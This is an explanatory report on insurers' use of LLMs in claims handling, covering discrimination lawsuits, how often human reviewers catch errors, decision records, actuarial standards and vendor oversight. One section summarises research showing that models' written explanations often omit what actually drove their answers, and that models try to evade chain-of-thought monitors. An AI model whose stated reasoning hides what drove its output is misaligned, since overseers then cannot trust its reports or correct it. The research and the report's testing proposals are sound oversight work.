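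State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for factors other than race. That could matter because a different mix of insurance claims can produce a large gap. But the court ruled in September 2023 that the plaintiffs needed only a plausible disparity, a specific policy and a causal connection between the two at that stage. It dismissed two of their three Fair Housing Act claims but allowed the third because homeowners' insurance is a service connected with buying a home. It also found that the McCarran-Ferguson Act did not block the case at that stage, since Illinois law does not require or condone claims handling that has racially unequal effects.

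The case has moved slowly since then. According to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge wrote in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The judge told the parties to identify the tools first and postponed claims data for the whole proposed class to a second phase. The court then granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). In February 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the court had not certified a class.

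The New York Times' *Where State Farm Sees 'a Lot of Fraud,' Black Customers See Discrimination* (2023) describes an earlier suit in which statistics also fell short. A customer's lawyer analysed State Farm's Illinois claims data and asked for a class action, but the judge found that the analysis alone did not justify one. A third suit, described in Insurance Business' *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*, is closer to disparate treatment. The plaintiffs, the Kellys, allege that State Farm used AI to scrutinise their claims more closely than those of white customers. One of the laws they cite, Section 1981, requires proof of intentional discrimination.

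The result of a name-swap test on an LLM would not fit neatly into either legal category. If changing only the name changed the LLM's suggestion, the system would be treating people differently because of a signal of race, even if nobody at the insurer intended it. No court appears to have settled how to classify such a result.

These cases give insurers mixed incentives to test. A test that finds a racial gap can become evidence for a plaintiff, which discourages testing. But the *Huskey* plaintiffs also allege that State Farm could have tested for bias cheaply and either failed to do so or ignored the results. An insurer that tests its LLM, investigates the gaps and corrects what it finds can answer that allegation much better than one that never tested.

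## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

An LLM that makes some mistakes can still be safe to use if the people who read its output catch them, and many insurers rely on this. In August 2026, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that the answer he hears most consistently to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. According to the NAIC's minutes, he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. An insurer that relies on human review for safety should test the reviewers as well as the LLM.

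### Automate, augment and support

Under the NAIC's Supplement, an AI system can *automate* a decision without human intervention, *augment* it by suggesting an answer, or only *support* it with information. Insurers report which level applies to each model they list as high-risk.

A system at the support level can still determine the outcome of a claim. Suppose a pipe freezes in an empty house, and the policy covers the damage only if the owner kept the heating on. A gas bill on page 140 of the file shows that the heating was on. The LLM's summary correctly reports that the house had been empty for three weeks and that the pipe froze, but it omits the gas bill. The summary counts as support because it doesn't suggest a decision. Even so, an adjuster who reads only the summary will probably deny the claim. A tool that suggested denial but mentioned the gas bill would count as augmentation,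 and would give the adjuster a better chance of deciding correctly.

The levels also describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how people use it. If adjusters accept every suggestion, a system classified as augmenting their decisions is effectively automating them. The Supplement's questions about human involvement don't cover what share of errors the human catches.

Imsirovic proposed a more demanding test for tools that extract medical facts or summarise claims. The reviewer should have enough information, time and authority to question a result. The adjuster in the frozen-pipe example might have the time and authority but lacks the information. Imsirovic would also expect a company to show a case in which a person challenged or changed a result. A large insurer could easily do this. If an LLM made 4,000 errors a year and reviewers caught only 1%, the insurer would still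 have 40 cases to show.

### How many errors get past review

Suppose testing against a reference set has shown that 2% of the hypothetical insurer's summaries contain a material error, which is 4,000 of its 200,000 files a year. If adjusters catch 60% of these errors, 1,600 files (0.8%) still end with an error. If they catch 30%, 2,800 files (1.4%) do. Testing the LLM alone would not reveal this difference, because the LLM is the same in both cases.

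Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct suggestions. If they wrongly change 0.5% of the 196,000 correct ones, they add 980 errors. With a 60% catch rate, this would raise total errors from 1,600 to 2,580.

A better model does not necessarily reduce the errors that reach customers, because people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking for one. Suppose a new LLM halves the error rate to 1%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%. The insurer still has 1,600 files a year with uncaught errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, demonstrated this effect in people searching cluttered images for a target. The participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a claim file is a different task, but adjusters could plausibly lose concentration in the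 same way.

An average catch rate can also hide which errors get through. Suppose 2,400 of the 4,000 errors are omissions, of which adjusters catch 20%, and 1,600 are false statements, of which they catch 70%. They catch 1,600 errors, or 40%, and miss 2,400. Omissions make up 1,920 of the missed errors, so giving adjusters more time to check the facts in the summary would do little about most of the errors they miss.

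### Measuring the catch rate

The most direct method is to plant errors. The insurer takes accurate summaries of real files, changes a date or deletes a decisive fact in each, and sends them to adjusters as part of their normal work. Airports test screeners the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. If adjusters catch 120 of 200 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. Over that range, about 1,300 to 1,900 bad files a year would get past review.

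The planted errors should resemble the LLM's real ones, including omissions, and they should be rare. If the insurer spread 200 errors over three months (50,000 files), the share of bad summaries would rise only from 2% to 2.4%. A training exercise in which half the summaries were wrong would probably overstate how many errors adjusters catch, since they would know to look for them. The software must also hold each decision on an altered file until someone has restored the correct summary, or the test could cause a wrongful denial.

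Override rates are much cheaper to collect. The insurer counts how often adjusters reject the LLM's suggestion, but the count doesn't show whether they were right to reject it:

| | Careful reviewers | Poor reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Good suggestions wrongly changed | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Override rate | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Files with an error after review | 2,580 | 4,956 |

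Both groups override suggestions at the same rate, but the poor reviewers leave more bad files than the 4,000 that accepting every suggestion would have left.

A very low override rate can show that reviewers are missing most errors. If 2% of suggestions are wrong and adjusters override only 0.2%, they catch at most 10% of the errors. But a tool that only summarises makes no suggestions to override, so the insurer needs another way to check whether reviewers catch its errors.

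One option is a blind second review, in which another adjuster decides a random sample of files from the original documents, without seeing the summary or the first adjuster's decision, and an expert settles any disagreement. This finds errors that nobody thought to plant, and it measures how many wrong decisions remain after review. But it measures the catch rate imprecisely, because only about 20 summaries in 1,000 files would contain a material error. If the first adjuster had caught 12 of those, the estimate would again be 60%, but the confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%. An insurer could sensibly use planted errors every quarter to measure the catch rate and a blind review every year to check the final decisions.

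Appeals are a poor substitute for either, because customers who appeal are not a random sample. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Medicare Advantage plans, the private health plans that cover many older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. The other denials, about 2.8 million, were never appealed.

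### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias means accepting a computer's advice when it is wrong. Most of the relevant experiments have studied doctors, and no published study appears to have measured how often claims adjusters catch errors in an LLM's summaries.

The study closest to an insurer's situation is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six written cases along with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Despite their training, bad advice still got through to these doctors, who scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. If the planted errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower,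 though part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice, since the other doctors had correct advice on every case.

Experienced reviewers are more likely to catch an AI system's errors, though they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. An insurer that replaces senior adjusters with junior ones when it introduces an LLM may therefore lose the reviewers most likely to catch the model's errors.

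Rosbach and colleagues' *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025) found a much smaller effect. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts may have resisted bad advice better because they had already committed to an answer. An insurer could imitate this by having adjusters record a provisional decision before they see the LLM's suggestion, but reading the file first would take up much of the time the LLM saves.

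Explanations of a model's output seem to give reviewers limited help in catching its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases. Advice from a deliberately biased model reduced their accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly help. Page references in an LLM's summary may work better because an adjuster can check each one, but they can't direct the adjuster to a page that the summary leaves out.

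Claims adjusters could miss omissions even more often than these results suggest. The radiologists followed bad advice even though they could see the whole mammogram, and an adjuster may see only the summary.

### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two lawsuits against health insurers concern what human reviewers did with a computer's output. Cigna's PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", according to Hilton in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*) checks whether the treatment on a claim matches the diagnosis. UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care. Neither system was a generative model, but the cases are relevant to LLMs because an insurer could put an LLM's suggestions through the same kind of review.

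In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that the insurer's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. The allegation follows a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. According to Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes another allegation, that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. Even 160 hours spent only on those claims would allow less than 10 seconds for each. Nobody can read a medical record in that time, so if these figures are right, the reviewers could have caught hardly any errors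 that depended on the record.

Cigna disputes this account. It told Becker's that the press had grossly mischaracterized PxDx, which it called "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments." In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived, given that Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposing that the plaintiffs file their class certification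 brief by 29 October. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

The UnitedHealth case began in November 2023. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, says nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

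The 90% error rate that the press often reports for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, if UnitedHealth had denied 100,000 claims, patients would have appealed 200 and won 180. Those results are troubling, but they show very little about the other 99,800 denials.

Staff incentives are better evidence about the quality of review. Potter describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict. The documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the model predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, reviewers had a strong reason not to disagree with the model, however much time or medical training they had. They would also have lacked the authority that Imsirovic considers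 necessary.

The surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgment. The company also had to produce records from its internal AI Review Board, and evaluation and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. It did not have to produce the source code. An insurer defending an LLM should expect similar demands, and could answer them far better with measured catch rates than with a policy stating that a human decides.

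The court has not decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies liability and notes that the court has not certified a class. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the class certification motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because a later *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

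### Laws requiring a human decision

Several states have responded to such disputes by allowing only clinicians to deny health care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity and requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make that decision. Since September 2025, Texas law has barred automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

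Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employees' health plans in September, and the state comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to enact similar rules for all state-regulated health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

These laws help because a named doctor can lose their licence and a patient can challenge that doctor's reasoning. Arizona also requires individual review, which would make it hard to defend approving a batch of denials with one click. But none of the California, Texas or Arizona laws sets a minimum review time or requires the insurer to measure how many errors the clinician catches. California does require insurers to review an AI tool's performance periodically, and Maryland requires this at least every quarter. An insurer could comply by testing only the tool, not the doctor who relies on it.

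Omissions are the largest gap in these laws. A doctor can review every denial individually and in good faith but still decide wrongly because an LLM's summary left out a failed earlier treatment. Texas's ban on partly automated denials might cover this if a court found that the summary made the decision partly automated, but an insurer would argue that the summary only provided information. The laws also apply only to health care, so they would not protect a homeowner whose gas bill is missing from a summary.

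Legislators could reduce this gap by requiring insurers to plant errors, including omissions, and report how many the clinicians catch. At 15 minutes per review, 200 planted errors a year would take 50 hours of clinicians' time, plus the work of preparing the files. Regulators would need to check the planted errors, because an insurer could otherwise choose obvious ones and report a high catch rate.

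## Keeping records and relying on vendors' models

When a policyholder appeals a denial, or an examiner picks it for review, the insurer has to work out what happened months earlier. The denial letter and the adjuster's notes may not be enough. If the adjuster relied on a summary that omitted a decisive page, the insurer needs to know whether the LLM received that page. Querying the LLM afterward won't show this, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

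### A record of one decision

In the frozen-pipe example, the policy covered the damage only if the owner had kept the heating on, and the proof was a gas bill on page 140. Suppose the hypothetical insurer runs search software on long files and sends the LLM only the 60 pages that look most relevant. A full record of the decision might read:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Frozen pipe, $9,400 of damage, $1,000 deductible |
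| Policy wording | Homeowners form, April 2025 edition |
| Model version | Vendor's version of 3 November 2025 |
| Instructions | Claims prompt, version 14, saved in full |
| Settings | Always choose the most probable token; 800 words at most |
| File | 212 pages, all readable |
| Retrieved documents | 60 pages chosen by search software, version 3.2; page 140 not among them |
| Tools | Policy lookup, which returned the heating condition |
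| Output | Summary, saved in full, suggesting denial for lack of proof of heating |
| Reviewer | Adjuster 27, who spent 6 minutes and opened 3 pages of the file |
| Final action | Denied on 12 January 2026; letter sent the next day |
| Later events | Appeal on 2 February; $8,400 paid on 9 February |

An examiner can see from the list of retrieved pages that the LLM never received the gas bill, so a better LLM would not have helped. The insurer can check by adding page 140 and running the file ten more times. If the suggestion changes to payment every time, the search software caused the error. The insurer can then search its records for other frozen-pipe claims in which the software left out a utility bill. Without the list, someone would have to reread every such file.

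The insurer has to save the output itself, because a rerun may not reproduce it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) gave an open model the same question 1,000 times, with the software set to always choose the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. Rounding in the calculations depends on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which token is most probable.

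At about 3 kilobytes of text a page, 60 pages and a summary take up roughly 200 kilobytes, so 200,000 records a year would need about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, since each record could become another copy of someone's medical history. The insurer can avoid most of the copying by storing page references and a hash of each document, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. It then has to keep the original documents for as long as the records.

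### Why the model's name is not enough

An LLM system changes much more often than its model does. Suppose the hypothetical insurer uses 3 versions of the model, 12 of the prompt and 4 of the search software in one year, and never changes two at once. That makes 16 changes and 17 different systems. If the insurer recorded only the model version, which is roughly the information requested in Exhibit C of the NAIC's Supplement, an examiner could not tell most of these systems apart.

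Imsirovic of AM Best made the same argument to regulators in August 2026. According to the NAIC's minutes, he said a modern AI system may include the prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions, so a company has to control much more than the model. An insurer should therefore validate and approve a particular combination of these parts, give it a number, and put that number in every decision record.

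Tools and permissions matter most for agents. Imsirovic cited a review by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 tools developers had built for agents over 16 months. Tools that change an outside system, rather than only read from it, grew from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures cover the whole economy, but they show how easily a developer can now connect an agent to a payment system. For an agent that pays claims, the record should list every action in order, the permission that allowed it and whether it was reversible.

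Insurers can easily overlook an AI agent's memory when keeping records. If an agent carries notes from one claim to the next, a remark about a dishonest roofer in March could affect an unrelated claim in June. The June file would not show the remark unless the insurer had logged the agent's notes.

### What the standards require in writing

Section 3.7 of ASOP No. 56 says only that the actuary "should consider" preparing and keeping documentation. Any documentation the actuary prepares should be clear enough for another actuary in the same practice area to assess whether the work was reasonable. The Actuarial Standards Board lets the amount of detail vary with the complexity and purpose of the work.

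That test concerns the actuary's own work. A second actuary could conclude that a validation study was reasonable from its sampling plan, its definition of a material error and its results, without being able to reconstruct any of the 200,000 claims. The standard's non-binding appendix comes closer to what is needed for an LLM. It lists restricted access to the model, a process for managing changes, secure back-ups and plans for keeping access to a model that depends on a vendor.

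Insurance law is stricter about records of individual claims. California's claims regulations require files detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct the relevant events, their dates and the insurer's actions. Insurers must keep these files for the current year and the four before it. The rule is older than LLMs, but an LLM summary that led an adjuster to deny a claim would very likely count as a relevant event.

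Section 4 of ASOP No. 56, on disclosure, uses the firmer "should". An actuary who issues an actuarial report should disclose in it the model's intended purpose, its material limitations and known weaknesses, and how far the actuary relied on experts or on models that other people developed. The actuary who estimates the LLM's error rate would disclose all this to the insurer's management. The household with the frozen pipe would not see the report, and the adjuster would see it only if someone passed it on.

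ASOP No. 56 defers to ASOP No. 41, on actuarial communications, for the rest. Under the current version of ASOP No. 41, a report should describe the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another qualified actuary to appraise the work. The standard is being revised. The Actuarial Standards Board (2024) approved a second draft in October 2024 that expanded the guidance on reliance on others, the part that matters most for vendor models. The board says the third draft expands the discussion of disclosures and explains what to do when ASOP No. 41 conflicts with a practice-area standard. Comments on that draft closed on 1 June 2026. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision (Third exposure draft)* (2026) lists 21 letters, including ones from Allstate, Hannover Life Re and Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data and models. The board does not appear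 to have adopted a final version, so the current one still applies.

Taken together, the standards leave records of individual automated decisions to the insurer. This is defensible, since an actuary can't document each of 200,000 claims. But an actuary who validates an LLM will need those records to investigate errors, and could reasonably refuse to sign the report unless the insurer keeps adequate logs.

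### Why an LLM's explanation is weak evidence

LLMs explain their suggestions fluently, and the explanations are often correct as arguments, but they are much less reliable as accounts of what produced the suggestions. This limits how much of this work an insurer can skip by having the LLM explain each suggestion.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. When the right answer to every sample question was option A, models chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning to support it. Across the paper's experiments, only 1 of 426 explanations for biased answers mentioned the bias. In a test on social stereotypes, models gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other details from the question.

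Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, do better but still leave a lot out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

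Research on models' internal calculations also shows that a model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it computed that answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

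However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. An LLM that has to combine six dates and two policy clauses may need to write them down, and a reader could spot a wrong date. The models in all of these experiments are now at least a year old, and newer ones may disclose more. But many vendors give customers only a summary of the reasoning, and a decision to deny a simple claim may need hardly any reasoning.

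An insurer can better find out why a system made a suggestion by changing the stated reason in the file and running it again. Suppose the LLM suggests denying a claim and cites late reporting. The insurer edits the file to show that the policyholder reported the loss on time, then runs it 20 times. If the LLM still suggests denial in 18 runs, late reporting probably did not cause the original suggestion. The test costs a few dollars a file, and the insurer must have saved the exact prompt, settings and documents to run it.

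### Reasons given to consumers

Under the NAIC's model law on claims practices, failing to give a reasonable and accurate explanation of a denial is an unfair practice. The explanation concerns the policy and the facts, so it can be correct even if nobody knows how the LLM produced its output. For example, a letter stating that the policy excludes flood damage and that a river flooded the house gives a good reason, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

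A stated reason can mislead when it is accurate but did not cause the decision. Suppose an LLM suggests denial more often when the claimant has a name common among Black Americans. Its explanation would probably cite a missing receipt, and the adjuster could confirm that the receipt was missing, but white claimants with missing receipts might still get paid. Every denial letter would be accurate, so only a name-swap test or a comparison between groups would reveal the discrimination.

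Insurers should not put the LLM's explanation in a denial letter without review. The adjuster should identify the policy clause and the page of evidence that support the denial, check both, and take responsibility for the stated reason. An insurer that answers the Supplement's question about explainability by citing the LLM's own explanations gives the examiner very little useful information.

### Relying on a model nobody can inspect

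Most insurers will buy their LLM, or buy claims software that sends documents to another company's LLM. ASOP No. 56 has separate provisions for an actuary's reliance on data from others (section 3.3, which refers the actuary to ASOP Nos. 23 and 41), models from others (section 3.4), and experts (section 3.5).

Section 3.4 applies when the actuary has limited ability to obtain information about a model or to understand how it works. Either limitation is enough, so the section covers an open-weight LLM, because nobody can fully interpret its weights even though anyone can download them. The actuary should disclose the extent of the reliance and make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of the developer's original purpose for the model, how it generally operates, its major sensitivities and dependencies, and its key strengths and limitations.

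The developer of a general-purpose LLM did not build it to decide insurance claims, so its intended purpose is itself a reason for caution. The vendor can supply some of the other information, but the insurer has to measure how sensitive the model is to a scanned invoice or an unusual exclusion. Under Section 3.4, the actuary should also make practical efforts to comply with the rest of the standard, including testing and validation. Anyone can compare a summary with the file without knowing how the model works, so a vendor's secrecy is less of an excuse for not testing than it may seem.

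Disclosing only that the actuary relied on a vendor's model gives management no new information. A more useful disclosure would state that the actuary could not examine the training data, tested the November version on 1,000 files, found material errors in 10, and has no evidence about later versions. However, ASOP No. 56 does not require actuaries to disclose confidential information, so a contract that makes test results confidential could keep them out of the report.

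Under section 3.5, an actuary deciding how far to rely on experts may consider whether other experts have reviewed the model, whether they disagree, and whether anyone has certified it against an industry or regulatory standard. These criteria suit hurricane models well because a Florida commission has reviewed such models since the 1990s, with a team of specialists who can inspect a vendor's confidential work. No comparable body reviews LLMs for insurance. Some vendors hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but these cover how a company runs its AI work and don't include an error rate.

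### What developers publish

Developers usually release a model card or system card with a new LLM. These documents can run to hundreds of pages and typically report scores on public tests, the training data's end date, known weaknesses, and results of tests for dangerous abilities. An actuary can learn a good deal from them about the model's general strengths and limitations.

Vendors' documents rarely cover what the model learned from. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, training method and data, citing competition and safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

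To learn how often a model misses a gas bill, an actuary needs results on files like the insurer's own. Even a complete list of training documents would not provide this, so more openness about training would help less than insurers might expect. Software firms that build claims tools on top of an LLM are better placed to provide such results. Insurers therefore have reason to ask these firms harder questions about their documentation, including how many files they tested, who decided the right answers, which LLM the product uses, and whether the firm can switch to another without telling customers.

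### Contract rights

Because the standards and the documentation leave these gaps, much depends on the contract with the vendor. Imsirovic singled out two controls, testing rights and notice of important updates, that insurers can find much harder to obtain than controls they run themselves.

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results or probing a product for weaknesses, so the insurer needs permission to test the product with altered files, swapped names and hidden instructions, and to show the results to its regulator. It also needs access to the logs, because it can't record which pages the LLM received if the vendor's software chooses them and keeps no list.

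The vendor's notice of a model change has to be longer than the insurer's retest. If the hypothetical insurer needs three weeks to retest and the vendor gives two weeks' notice, an untested model will process about 4,000 files in the week between. It is better still to use a fixed version. Many LLM providers offer dated versions that should not change until the provider retires them, whereas a general product name may point to a new model overnight. The provider can still change safety filters or other software around a fixed version, so the contract should cover those changes too.

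An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers controls which version it uses, so it can keep a copy for five years and rerun a disputed claim. But it must also handle security and maintenance, and it may have to accept a weaker model. That could be worthwhile for extracting dates from letters, but probably not for judging whether an exclusion applies, where even strong models make many mistakes.

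Small insurers have little power to negotiate any of this with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They could buy through a software firm that has negotiated on behalf of many insurers, or regulators could demand the information directly.

### The NAIC's proposed vendor registry

The NAIC has been working on the second option. The first draft of its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (December 2025) would have required vendors to register with states before insurers could use their products for pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing or fraud detection. It would also have let states demand a model for review and disapprove it.

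The draft drew 23 comment letters. NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) records the arguments at a February meeting. Kristin Abbott of the property insurers' association APCIA called the draft unworkable and said that vendors for whom US insurance is a sideline might refuse to comply, which would cut insurers off from their technology. AHIP, which represents health insurers, questioned whether states have authority over vendors. ACLI wanted registration to be voluntary and to exclude data vendors. Verisk's representative said that there may be thousands of vendors and that claims and fraud detection raise additional complications.

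Consumer advocates wanted the broad version. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook compared a light mandatory registration to the forms any new supplier fills in, and warned that serious risks can emerge in uses nobody thought to cover. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute urged regulators to keep claims in scope because consumers already can't find out how software values their damaged cars.

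Industry won most of these points. *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (Silverstein, 2026) reports that in March the group still expected a registration requirement to remain, though it presented this as a route to transparency and not a full licence. By July the requirement had gone, and NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) instead encourages vendors to register voluntarily. This first phase covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance.

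A vendor that registers would describe each model's purpose, inputs, limitations, performance and validation, and report material changes. Each year a senior leader with technical expertise would attest that the vendor's governance works and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. Insurers would remain fully responsible for validating what they buy. The one real sanction the draft keeps is that a regulator may bar insurers from using a vendor's product for pricing or underwriting if the vendor refuses to give the regulator information.

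The draft doesn't cover the hypothetical insurer's claims LLM, but it would cover a tool that recommends accepting or declining a property risk. It is less clear whether the draft covers extraction tools. They don't give underwriting advice, but the draft defines underwriting data to include output from other companies' models, so a vendor that turns submissions into data fields might count as a data vendor. The company that made the underlying LLM could plausibly argue that it supplies neither underwriting advice nor underwriting data.

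The attestation also fits LLMs badly. A firm that sells a pricing model for Ohio can check Ohio's law, but a general LLM provider doesn't know how thousands of customers use its model. Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026) reports that some commenters at the August meeting asked for attestations better tailored to vendors. Nevada's regulators argued that a model's mathematics could stay confidential, but that consumers should be able to learn that an outside model affected them and correct errors in the data.

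The group planned to revise the draft for possible adoption at its 16 November session at the Fall National Meeting, but the NAIC does not appear to have announced an adoption. The objection about legal authority has some force, but the December draft went too far only in its plan to approve vendors' governance. A short compulsory form naming the product, the underlying LLM and the insurers that use it would be a small burden on vendors. Leaving out claims excludes one of the most common uses of LLMs in insurance.

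### When many insurers depend on one provider

Knowing who uses which LLM matters because a single provider's failure can affect many insurers at once. Suppose 20 insurers each face a 5% chance a year of a serious LLM failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least 10 insurers have one in the same year is about 1 in 90 million. If all 20 use one provider and their LLMs fail only when it does, the chance is 5%. Each insurer's own risk is 5% in both cases, so an examiner who reviewed only one insurer, even perfectly, could not tell whether the others were likely to have failures at the same time.

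Outages are less worrying than silent errors, because everyone notices an outage. At the August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada's insurance division raised the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update in July 2024 disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines. During an outage, insurers could go back to reading files by hand if they still had the staff. A silent error could last much longer. If an update made an LLM misread the exclusion for frozen pipes, 20 insurers using it might each see a modest rise in denials during a cold snap and attribute it to the weather.

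Shared errors also remove a protection that consumers have now. A life insurance applicant whom one company wrongly classifies as a current smoker can apply to another. If five companies use the same LLM to extract medical facts, all five may make the same mistake, and the applicant will reasonably conclude that the classification is right.

Using models from several providers protects an insurer better against outages than against errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so models picking at random among the three wrong ones would have agreed about 33% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies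 had built the models.

Imsirovic suggested that each insurer consider whether it understands how a system behaves, whether it can test and override it, and how hard it would be to replace. These are good questions, but he noted that each insurer may see only its own dependence. Regulators could find out how many insurers depend on the same vendor by combining the vendor names that insurers already report in examinations. They could also give insurers that share an LLM the same 500 test files and look for errors they share, which would reveal a common weakness before an event such as a cold snap exposed it.

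The EU has gone further. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, and in November 2025 European supervisors used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical and subject to direct oversight. The list included Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, through which many companies access LLMs, but no company whose main business is developing LLMs.

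## Monitoring after deployment

A validation study describes how a system performed when the insurer tested it. The insurer may then use the system for years, and the system's error rate can rise even if nobody at the company changes anything. The insurer would see little sign of this without checking, so it has to keep measuring errors after launch.

### What can change

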